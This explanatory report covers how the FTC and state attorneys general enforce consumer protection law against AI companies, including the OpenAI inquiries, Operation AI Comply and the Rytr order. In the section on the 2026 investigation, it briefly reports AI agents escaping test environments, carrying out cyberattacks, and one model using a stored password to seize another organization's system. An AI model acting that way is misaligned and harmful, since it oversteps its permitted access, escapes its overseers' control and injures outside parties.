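# The FTC and state attorneys general as enforcers against AI companies

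## What can the FTC and a state attorney general each do to an AI company?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency that enforces federal consumer protection law, and it shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice. A state attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, elected in most states, who can sue companies under that state's law. Since 2023, both have turned their attention to AI companies, especially the makers of chatbots, which are programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that converse with users in ordinary language.

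Neither the FTC nor a state attorney general needs a statute about AI to act against an AI company. Both rely mainly on general bans on unfair or deceptive business practices, which apply to chatbots just as they apply to cars or diet pills. As the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wrote in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, "No law has an AI exemption." Kentucky used such laws in 2026 to sue Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) counted this as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and nine more states followed in October.

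The federal and state bans are worded similarly. The remedies differ more, especially when it comes to money. A state can usually ask for a fine the first time a company breaks the law, while the FTC generally cannot.

### The tests for deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Unfairness and deception have separate tests, and the FTC needs to satisfy only one. The FTC (2025) defines deception as a material claim, omission or practice that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. A claim is material, roughly, if it matters to the consumer's choice. Because omissions count, a company that sells a chatbot as a homework helper and doesn't disclose a known danger to children could be liable even if everything it published was true. The definition does not require an intent to deceive. The FTC has also applied it to firms that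 supply others with the tools for deception, under a theory known as means and instrumentalities.

Unfairness does not require a misleading claim at all. The test is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, at section 45(n), and it has three parts:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

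Congress added this wording in 1994. It also provided that the FTC may treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as the primary basis for finding it.

A chatbot that encourages some users to harm themselves plainly causes substantial injury. Whether users could have avoided it would depend on what teenagers and their parents knew and which controls the company gave them. The FTC could have more trouble with the third part of the test, whether the product's benefits outweigh the injury, since the company would point to the millions of people who find it useful. The FTC doesn't have to weigh harms against benefits when a company makes a false claim about safety, so deception is probably the easier charge to bring over a general-purpose chatbot.

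### How an FTC case proceeds

An FTC consumer protection case normally starts out of public view with a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request that the agency issues before any lawsuit. OpenAI received one in 2023. The FTC's consumer protection staff cannot use ordinary subpoenas in these investigations, but a civil investigative demand lets them obtain documents, physical items and oral testimony, and require the company to write reports and answer questions. A company that objects can petition the commissioners, who head the agency, to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still does not comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

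After the investigation, the commissioners decide whether they have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law. If they do, they can issue a complaint, which the company must then settle or contest.

A company that settles with the FTC signs a consent order. It accepts duties or bans, usually without admitting wrongdoing, and gives up its right to have a court review the order. The FTC normally takes public comment on the proposed order for thirty days before deciding whether to make it final.

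A company that contests an FTC complaint gets a trial before an administrative law judge at the agency. Either side can appeal the decision to the commissioners, and the company can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. An order to stop the practice generally becomes binding 60 days after the FTC serves it, unless the commissioners or a court suspend it. The FTC can also bypass its own tribunal and ask a federal district court for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act.

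For most companies, the financial risk begins with the final order. Congress set the maximum civil penalty for breaking such an order at $10,000 per violation, which the FTC adjusts for inflation. If a company keeps disobeying, each day counts as a separate violation. *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (eCFR, 2025), in the online edition of federal regulations, puts the current maximum at $53,088. The maximum did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data. White House budget director Vought (2026) therefore told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using the 2025 amounts.

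The FTC's commissioners may also reopen a final order and set it aside if they conclude that the facts or the law have changed, or that the public interest requires it. They did so with an order against the AI writing company Rytr.

A 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, compels a company to answer questions in writing, as a civil investigative demand can. But the FTC can use 6(b) orders for broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so receiving one does not by itself mean that the FTC suspects the company of breaking the law. The FTC may publish parts of what it learns. When it sent 6(b) orders to OpenAI and six other chatbot companies in September 2025, it presented the inquiry as a study of how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers.

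The penalty for ignoring one is also small. After a notice of default and a thirty-day grace period, a company owes up to $698 a day, or about $255,000 for a full year. The FTC can also ask a federal court to order compliance, which is the stronger threat.

### The FTC's limits on money

The FTC generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first breach of Section 5. *What Can You Buy for $51,744*, by advertising lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that the agency cannot normally fine an advertiser just for deceptive advertising, but can if the advertiser has broken an FTC rule or a consent order.

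Refunds to consumers used to fill part of this gap. For decades the FTC sued under Section 13(b), which mentions only injunctions, and judges also ordered defendants to return the money. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding unanimously that Section 13(b) does not let courts order defendants to return money. A lower court had ordered the defendant, a payday lender, to pay about $1.27 billion.

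The remaining route to refunds in an ordinary Section 5 case is Section 19 of the FTC Act, and it is slow. The FTC must first win a final order through its administrative process, wait for any court review to end, and then file a second suit. There it must prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That standard is harder to meet when an AI company did some safety testing and then oversold the results than when it ran an outright scam. A company can still agree to pay refunds in a settlement, but the FTC now has less leverage because its alternative to settling is weaker.

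The FTC's position is much stronger if the company has broken a specific rule. It can then seek civil penalties for a first violation if the company knew or should have known that the rule prohibited its conduct, and it can sue for refunds regardless of what the company knew. The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists rules and laws on telemarketing, online subscriptions, and reviews and testimonials among those that carry penalties. The result can look arbitrary, because a company risks a fine for a first violation if it puts a false promise in invented reviews from parents, but not if it makes the same promise itself.

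The FTC could close the gap by writing a rule about chatbots. This would take time, because the agency would need reason to believe that the harmful practice is prevalent and would have to offer hearings with limited rights of cross-examination. The FTC can also fine a company that knowingly engages in a practice the agency has already found unlawful in a case against someone else. But Congress excluded consent orders from this power, so a settlement with one chatbot maker does not expose its competitors to penalties.

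The exception most relevant to chatbots is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA and the FTC rule that implements it require an online service to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. This applies to services directed to children and to any operator that actually knows it is collecting a child's data. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation, including for a first offence.

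State attorneys general can enforce COPPA too, by suing in federal court on behalf of their residents. Florida chose not to use this power against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues instead that collecting children's data in breach of COPPA is an unfair practice under Florida law. It also disclaims every federal claim, which probably helps keep the case in state court. COPPA gives neither the FTC nor the states much help with teenagers, because it protects only children under 13.

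### What a state statute allows

States have their own consumer protection statutes, with varying definitions and dollar amounts. Florida, for example, has already used its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act against OpenAI. The act's test for deception closely follows the federal one, but the act also bans "unconscionable" practices, which Florida's lawyers describe in the complaint as those that "shock the conscience". The lawyers argue unfairness under both the three-part federal test and an older, looser standard based on whether conduct is immoral, oppressive or contrary to public policy.

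Before filing suit, the attorney general has roughly the same powers as the FTC. Under the Florida Statutes' *Investigative powers of enforcing authority* (2024), the attorney general can subpoena witnesses and collect evidence once there is reason to believe that someone has violated the act. The state's remedies go further than the FTC's, since it can ask a court to declare a practice illegal, forbid it, and award actual damages on behalf of consumers, according to the text in Syfert Injury Law Firm's *Florida Statute 501.207* (2025).

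The state can also seek a civil penalty without first obtaining an order and waiting for the company to break it. The Florida Statutes' *Civil penalty* section sets the maximum at $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation can be willful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. This is much easier to prove than the dishonesty or fraud that the FTC must show under Section 19 even to recover consumers' losses.

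A state attorney general may also be able to bring other claims. Florida's lawyers added negligence, defective design and public nuisance to their case and sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

The main limit on a state attorney general is territorial. Florida can seek penalties and damages for what happened to Floridians, and its lawyers asked the court to stop the contested practices in Florida. People elsewhere depend on their own attorneys general. Iowa, Arizona and six other states sued OpenAI in eight separate state courts in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

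### A worked example

Suppose a company advertises its chatbot for 100 days as safe for teenagers, although its own tests show that the safeguards often fail. Because of the advertisements, 20,000 households nationwide subscribe, including 1,000 in Florida, and each pays $60 before cancelling.

The claim is plausible. Florida's lawyers cite OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) quotes an advertisement that promised "always-on teen safety protections". Florida alleges that such assurances were false. OpenAI, responding to the October suits, said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

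The FTC acts first. It uses a civil investigative demand to get the test results, issues a complaint for deception, and settles for a consent order that forbids the company to misrepresent the chatbot's safety. The company pays no civil penalty for the 100 days. The households have lost $1.2 million in total, and they get it back only if the company agrees to pay or the FTC litigates a Section 19 case to the end.

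Now suppose the company breaks the order by running the same campaign for another 100 days, with the same results. This time the FTC can ask for penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

Florida does not have to wait for the second campaign. The FTC's settlement does not prevent the state from suing under its own statute over the first one. Because the company had seen its own test results, Florida could readily argue that it should have known the claim was deceptive. The state could seek $60,000 in damages for its 1,000 households, plus penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The maximum total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation:

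| What counts as one violation | FTC, first campaign | FTC, second campaign, in breach of the order | Florida, first campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign | $0 | $53,088 | $10,000 |
| Each of the 100 days | $0 | $5,308,800 | $1,000,000 |
| Each household that subscribed | $0 | $1,061,760,000 | $10,000,000 |

COPPA would change the FTC's first column. If the company also knew that 500 of its users were under 13 and collected their data without parental consent, the FTC could immediately seek up to $26.5 million, counting one violation per child.

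Courts decide how to count violations, and they can award far less than the maximum. Federal law expressly allows a daily count when a company keeps disobeying an order, but Florida's penalty section refers only to "each such violation" and doesn't define how to count them. For breaches of FTC rules, Congress requires judges to consider the company's culpability, any history of similar conduct, its ability to pay, and the effect on its ability to stay in business. The billion-dollar figure in the table is a theoretical maximum, and a court would be unlikely to impose a penalty close to it over $1.2 million in lost subscription fees.

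## What has come of the FTC's inquiries into OpenAI and other chatbot makers?

As of early December 2026, none of the FTC's three main consumer protection inquiries into chatbot makers appears to have led to a complaint or a settlement. The agency sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand in 2023 and ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots in 2025. In 2026 it opened a broader investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the chatbot Claude) and other AI companies.

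The public has seen a good deal of what the FTC asked and almost nothing of what the companies answered.

### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

The first inquiry became public on July 13, 2023, when the Washington Post published a leaked, partly redacted copy of the FTC's demand to OpenAI. The demand was 20 pages long, according to Hamilton's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (2023), and included 49 questions and 17 categories of documents, according to Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked the FTC in March to investigate OpenAI and had added to its complaint three days before the leak, according to LexBlog. It is unclear whether the complaint prompted the demand.

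The FTC told OpenAI that it was investigating whether the company had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" and whether its practices risked harming consumers, including their reputations. The FTC also intended to decide whether seeking money from OpenAI would be in the public interest, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Mintz, another law firm, thought the investigation could end in fines or a consent order, but that a consent order was more likely because the FTC's power to impose fines is limited.

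Many of the privacy questions concerned training data. The FTC asked whether OpenAI had scraped its data from websites or bought it, how it vetted the data, and what it did to remove personal information. It also asked about a March 2023 bug that showed some users other people's chat titles and payment-related information. OpenAI had to state how many users the bug affected and how the company responded.

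The FTC asked OpenAI about harm to people's reputations because chatbots sometimes produce false, damaging statements about real people. It asked what complaints the company had received about this, how it tested for the problem, and whether it treated public figures differently. An unfairness case is conceivable, since a person falsely accused of a crime in ChatGPT's output may never have used the product and so could not have avoided the injury.

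The FTC asked how OpenAI assessed the safety of its products before release and how it retrained its models afterward. It also requested complaints about the "safety challenges" that OpenAI had listed in its own report on GPT-4, which ranged from false answers to weapons proliferation and job losses. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* suggested that the FTC asked such broad questions to educate itself about a new technology and to find internal information that contradicted OpenAI's public statements.

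The marketing questions would have helped the FTC compare OpenAI's claims with its test results. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* lists requests for all advertisements and public statements about the products' capabilities and accuracy, all disclosures about their risks, and any research into what consumers understood. If OpenAI's tests had shown that ChatGPT was less reliable than its advertisements claimed, the FTC would have had a basis for an ordinary deception case.

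OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the leak did not help build trust, but promised to work with the FTC. "We are confident we follow the law," he wrote.

The main political objection came two months later from Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In a letter to FTC Chair Lina Khan (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023), Cruz argued that Congress had never explicitly authorized the agency to police AI. He accepted that the FTC could sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but complained that it now wanted to regulate a tool's design instead of the harm people did with it. He compared this to regulating how cell phones are built in order to enforce the do-not-call list. He also thought that the agency's questions about disinformation and the content of training data would draw it into policing lawful speech.

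This argument is weak as an objection to the whole demand. Section 5 does not list the technologies it covers, and the FTC has brought many cases over false advertising and poor data security. Cruz's objection to the disinformation questions was stronger, because it is hard to see what unfair or deceptive practice some of them were meant to uncover.

Cruz also asked whether the FTC had evidence of a violation before it sent the demand. He himself described the statute as requiring only that the FTC have reason to believe OpenAI possessed relevant evidence. The stricter test applies only if the FTC later brings a complaint.

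More than three years after the leak, the FTC does not appear to have announced a complaint, a settlement or the closing of the investigation. EPIC (2024) filed its own complaint about OpenAI with the agency in October 2024, which suggests that EPIC did not consider the matter settled. In March 2025, Wayne filed a Freedom of Information Act request, *FTC Investigation of OpenAI* (2025), for the investigative file, including any final report. The request's public page lists no estimated completion date. Wayne described the investigation as one into anticompetitive practices, so the request may not have matched the consumer protection file.

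### The 2025 study of companion chatbots

The FTC announced its next inquiry itself, issuing 6(b) orders on September 11, 2025, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, but not to Anthropic. Lennett (2025) reported in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that the commissioners approved the orders 3-0, at a time when the agency had no Democratic members. Weeks earlier, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide.

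The FTC said chatbots can communicate like a friend or confidant, which may lead children and teenagers to trust and form relationships with them. It defines a companion product broadly, as any program that uses generative AI to simulate human-like communication, for instance by offering emotional support, entertainment or educational advice. The definition includes ChatGPT, even though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant.

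The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 numbered requests, many with long lists of sub-questions, and gave each company 45 days to respond. A company official had to swear to the answers. The FTC grouped its interests into eight areas:

| Area | Examples of what each company had to provide |
|---|---|
| Making money from engagement | Monthly revenue by age group, and any link the company had drawn between revenue and time spent chatting |
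| Processing inputs and generating responses | The use of filters, memories and hidden instructions, and any differences by age |
| Developing and approving characters | How the company decides which characters to offer, and the 100 most popular in each age group |
| Testing and monitoring for harm | Each assessment before and after release, and the job title of whoever approved the release |
| Reducing harm, particularly to children | Every safeguard the company considered or tested, and why it rejected any of them |
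| Advertising and disclosures | Claims about accuracy, and about characters that pose as licensed professionals |
| Enforcing rules and age limits | Methods of checking age, including those the company considered but did not use |
| Using and sharing personal information | What the company collects from conversations, how long it keeps it, and who receives it |

The study includes teenagers aged 13 to 17, whom COPPA does not cover, as well as younger children. The FTC also asked each company how it had decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations and how common these were among minors.

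Two commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Mark Meador, issued separate statements. Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that she had encouraged the agency to conduct such a study. She was concerned by reports that chatbots had held alarming conversations with young users, and that employees may have warned their companies that they were doing too little to protect those users. The order follows up by requiring documents about concerns that employees or contractors had raised. These documents could be very important in a later lawsuit, because evidence that a company ignored an internal warning would help the FTC meet the demanding standard for refunds under Section 19.

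The companies' answers were due in late October 2025 at the earliest, though the FTC invited them to negotiate narrower requests. Lennett found no announced date for completing the study. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a report or brought an enforcement case based on the study. States have meanwhile sued two of the recipients, Character Technologies and OpenAI.

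The FTC promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so even if it publishes a report, parents might not learn which chatbot to avoid. For example, they could learn that several of the seven companies had released chatbots without testing them on teenage users, but not which companies.

### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

On September 30, 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the safety of their products (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The New York Post had first reported the investigation. CBS News reported that it had begun that summer (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026).

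By then, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that AI agents had escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks. OpenAI's models had compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Walker reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed that breach in July, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

In October, Anthropic gave details of further incidents in its filing for an initial public offering (IPO). *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that four of the company's models had reached real computer systems because an error left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet. One model used a stored password to take control of another organization's system and viewed one person's personal data.

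Such incidents are hard to address under consumer protection law because the systems belonged to other organizations, and an unfairness case requires substantial injury to consumers. The FTC might more easily argue deception if a company had assured its customers that its safeguards worked while its own records showed them failing.

The document demands followed on October 14. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) attributed most of the details to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. That person said that each demand was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the FTC planned to make top executives testify.

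An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The best public evidence of what the FTC wants comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. Almazora reports that the company disclosed that the demand covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Reports of the demands' exact length and of a request for marketing materials still seem to rest on unnamed sources.

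An FTC spokesperson confirmed on the day of Anthropic's filing that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Curi thought this appeared to bear out Anthropic's warning to investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. But the spokesperson also said that individuals at other AI companies had received demands to testify, without naming them, so the evidence that the FTC singled out Anthropic is thin. No later step in the investigation appears to have become public by early December.

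*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also extends to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Curi's unnamed source said that demands to third-party AI organizations would come later, and as of October 26 only OpenAI and Anthropic were known to have received document demands. The FTC can demand evidence from anyone likely to have it, and evaluators may hold test results that AI companies have not published, so a demand to METR would not necessarily mean that the FTC suspected it of anything.

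It is unclear whether the FTC is looking for companies that deceive people by understating the dangers of their products, by exaggerating them, or both. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has backed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. Walker reports that he has also accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting regulation that would serve as a "moat" against smaller competitors.

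### What an inquiry can achieve without a lawsuit

An inquiry cannot by itself force a company to change its product or repay its customers, but it can put pressure on the company. Anthropic told investors that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Curi. This is weak evidence that any change will happen, since companies use investor filings to warn of almost everything that might go wrong. Still, a chatbot maker that has to explain under oath why it rejected one safeguard may well be more careful about rejecting another.

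Inquiries also give the FTC information that it could not get from published sources. Holyoak expected the companion chatbot study to inform the public and lawmakers as well as the agency's own enforcement. Other companies can learn from the FTC's questions, but only if a demand becomes public. ArentFox Schiff read the leaked 2023 demand as a guide to what the FTC cared about, and any AI company could have used it to check its own advertising and data practices.

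Secrecy also makes it hard to judge what an investigation has achieved. As ArentFox Schiff explains, outsiders rarely learn that an FTC investigation exists until the agency sues or closes it. Many investigations end without any action, and the FTC only sometimes publishes a letter when it closes one. Outsiders can't tell whether the FTC decided years ago that OpenAI's answers to the 2023 demand were satisfactory, dropped the matter when its leadership changed, or carried the evidence over into the 2026 investigation.

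Other inquiries may be known only to the FTC and the companies involved. The public learned of the 2023 demand from a leak, and Anthropic described the demand it received in a filing to sell shares. A chatbot maker that isn't selling shares could answer a similar demand and never mention it.

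## What did Operation AI Comply punish, and why did the FTC undo the Rytr order?

The FTC's inquiries into the big chatbot makers have produced no public cases so far, but the agency has sued several smaller companies over AI. It announced its best-known batch, the five cases of Operation AI Comply, on September 25, 2024. Four were about false promises, and their settlements still stand. The fifth was against Rytr, whose AI tool wrote customer reviews. The FTC made its settlement with Rytr final in December 2024 and cancelled it a year later.

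### The five cases

| Company | What it offered | Harm the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | Subscribers paid for a service that could not replace a lawyer | Final FTC order in January 2025: $193,000 and a ban on unproven claims |
| Ascend Ecom | Online stores that AI tools would make profitable | Customers lost at least $25 million | Settlement with the FTC in 2025: ban on selling business opportunities, $25 million judgment, partly suspended |
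| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Training and ready-made stores for an "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire" | Customers paid up to $35,000 per store and made little or nothing | Settlement with the FTC in May 2025: similar ban, $9.8 million judgment, partly suspended |
| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from stores using AI-powered software | Customers lost more than $15.9 million | Settlement with the FTC in July 2025: similar ban, $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
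| Rytr | A tool that wrote customer reviews | Fake reviews would mislead shoppers and hurt honest sellers | Ban on review-writing services, which the FTC lifted in December 2025 |

None of these companies was a frontier developer, meaning one that builds the most capable AI models.

DoNotPay's product came closest to what the public would recognize as an AI chatbot. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's and had not hired any lawyers. DoNotPay also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, using only the customer's email address. The final order required the company to tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement.

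The three store sellers ran much the same business. Customers paid tens of thousands of dollars for an online shop on a platform such as Amazon or Walmart, and the promised profits rarely came. Ascend allegedly threatened to withhold its "guaranteed buyback" from customers who left bad reviews. FBA Machine was called Passive Scaling until its owner renamed it after customers demanded refunds and sued. The FTC sued FBA Machine in June 2024, three months before the sweep.

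AI was mostly a selling point in these three cases, and the alleged frauds would have worked almost as well with any other impressive-sounding software. FTC staff called them "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to the law firm Reed Smith. Arnold & Porter (2024), another law firm, treated DoNotPay as another ordinary deceptive marketing case and considered only Rytr novel.

The four surviving settlements total about $50.7 million, but customers will get back less because the store sellers could not pay in full and the FTC agreed to suspend part of each judgment against them. The FTC sued Ascend under its Business Opportunity Rule as well as the FTC Act, according to Midpage (2025), and a rule violation gives the agency a quicker route to refunds. DoNotPay, from which the FTC obtained $193,000, is a closer parallel to a chatbot maker that overstates what its product can do.

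### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, including ones for emails, blog posts and story plots. It charged $9 a month for limited output or $29 for unlimited, and earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023. In April 2021 it added a function called "Testimonial & Review". A user chose a language and a tone, typed a few keywords, and received up to three reviews to copy.

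The AI supplied much of the detail in the reviews. The FTC's complaint against Rytr describes a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool produced a review by a supposed dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

Some subscribers used the function to generate more reviews than any honest reviewer would need. Twenty-four of them generated more than 10,000 each. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of nearly one a minute.

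The FTC charged that Rytr had given its users the means and instrumentalities to deceive consumers, and that offering the service was itself an unfair practice. It argued that shoppers could not tell the generated reviews from real ones and that honest competitors would lose sales. It also asserted that the review-writing function had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use" and that its "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews.

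Rytr settled, and the order, final on December 16, 2024, banned it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose. The Federal Register (2024) notice lists reporting and record-keeping duties but no payment, and sets a 20-year term. Rytr had already withdrawn its review-writing function before the FTC announced the case.

Two technology trade groups and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the FTC was punishing a company for what its customers might do. In its replies, the FTC (2024) described the case as "narrowly focused" and denied concluding that every review-writing service was illegal. It also rejected supporters' requests to go further, including one that Rytr carry out impact assessments of its AI services.

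### The two dissents

The commissioners voted 5-0 for each of the other four cases but split 3-2 over Rytr, with the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voting against it.

The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traced the means-and-instrumentalities theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labeled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought from it knew the labels were false. The Court still held it responsible for giving the shops the means to defraud their customers.

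Ferguson thought Rytr was different because its tool could produce honest reviews as well as dishonest ones. He argued that under the majority's theory, makers of pencils, printers and word processors would also be breaking the law. He accepted that the FTC could act against a seller of such a product, but only if the seller knew or had reason to know that a customer would use it to deceive. He also thought that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write threatened free speech.

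He conceded that he might have supported filing the complaint if the review function had no legitimate use. But he wrote that the majority had offered no facts to show that it had none, and had not identified any published review generated by Rytr.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, defended Rytr's tool as a drafting aid. She suggested that even a wrong detail could be useful, since a dog owner who reads in a draft that the shampoo reduces shedding might remember that it made the shedding worse, and say so. She considered a complete ban on review services excessive. She also warned the FTC against using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject, because other companies treat settlements as a guide to the law.

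### How the FTC reversed itself

In July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan also told the agency to review investigations begun under the previous administration (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). These would have included the 2023 investigation of OpenAI if it was still open.

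The FTC set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025. By then Ferguson was its chair, and he and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were its only members, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Inside Privacy described this as the agency's first action under the plan. Because Rytr consented, the FTC could skip the usual formal notice and thirty-day reply period.

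In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners described three recognized forms of means-and-instrumentalities liability and found that the complaint fit none of them:

- **Deceptive marketing material.** A manufacturer might give shops a false price list, which they then show to customers. The commissioners found no allegation that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material.
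- **An inherently deceptive product.** Ferguson's dissent gives the example of punch boards made for illegal lotteries. The commissioners reasoned that Rytr's tool had honest uses.
- **Knowledge of the deception.** A clockmaker once licensed its trademark to a firm that it knew was using the name to mislead buyers. The commissioners found no allegation that Rytr knew, or should have known, that its users were breaking the law.

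They rejected the unfairness charge too. In their view, the complaint did not show that the tool was likely to cause substantial injury, or that any injury outweighed the benefits.

### Was the legal reasoning sound?

The commissioners were least convincing on whether the tool was inherently deceptive. They wrote that the 2024 complaint acknowledged honest uses, such as creating an editable first draft, and cited its seventh paragraph. But that paragraph is a single sentence about how quickly and easily the service generates "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews", and it doesn't mention drafts or honest uses. Later in the complaint, the FTC asserted that there were practically no honest uses.

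Consumer groups had defended the original case during the settlement's comment period. Truth in Advertising (2024) pointed out that users could get a review without entering anything about their own experience. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that the tool's design made misleading and fraudulent reviews by far its most likely use. These points weaken Ferguson's comparison with pencils, because a pencil doesn't invent the details in a review. The ban also did not cover word processors or general writing assistants, unless Rytr promoted them for writing reviews.

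Still, the tool had uses beyond the most likely one. Someone who had really bought the shampoo could have corrected the draft before posting it, so the 2024 majority overstated its case when it almost entirely dismissed legitimate uses.

The majority would have done better to focus on what Rytr knew. Rytr's records showed the bulk users. One subscriber produced 39,200 reviews of imitation luxury goods in a month, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for that. The records might well have given the company reason to know what was going on. But the FTC never alleged that anyone at Rytr had noticed, or that the reviews had appeared anywhere, though the agency had the text of at least some of them and could have searched for matches online.

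The complaint was therefore probably too weak as written, though the FTC might have been able to fix it. Ferguson and Meador went further and stated that Rytr's services "did not violate Section 5". A weak complaint cannot establish that, and because Rytr settled, no judge heard evidence about what its subscribers did with the reviews.

Under the statute, a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury, so the FTC did not have to wait for a fake review to fool someone, and the bulk users gave it some reason to expect that one would. The commissioners also argued that the tool's speed and ease of use contradicted the claim that it had no legitimate use, but these qualities help a fraudster at least as much as an honest customer.

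The new approach could make unfairness cases against AI companies harder to bring. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will now require evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness. That requirement would matter less in a case about a chatbot that had encouraged users to harm themselves, because the FTC could point to actual injuries. The limits on means-and-instrumentalities liability would also matter less, since the company would be dealing directly with the person it harmed.

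### Did the innovation policy make a difference?

The legal finding would probably have been enough to cancel the order. When the FTC reviews an order on public interest grounds, it weighs the need for the change against the need to keep the order. If Rytr had broken no law, the FTC had little reason to supervise it for 20 years. Ferguson and Holyoak had reached the same legal conclusion ten months before the AI Action Plan existed.

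The commissioners' finding that the order burdened innovation added little, because they inferred the burden from the lack of a violation. They cited no sales that Rytr had lost and no company that had held back a product. Holyoak had reasonably worried that other developers would take the settlement as a warning, but the commissioners offered no evidence that any had.

The plan probably explains why the FTC reopened a small, year-old settlement that the company had accepted. It is less of a threat to orders with a firmer legal basis. The commissioners cited the DoNotPay order as an example of how the FTC holds companies accountable for deceiving consumers about their AI, and promised to keep doing so. Ferguson had supported that case from the start.

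### The cases that followed

The FTC has kept that promise, at least against smaller companies. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted 13 cases of "AI-washing" (false or exaggerated claims about AI) between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses.

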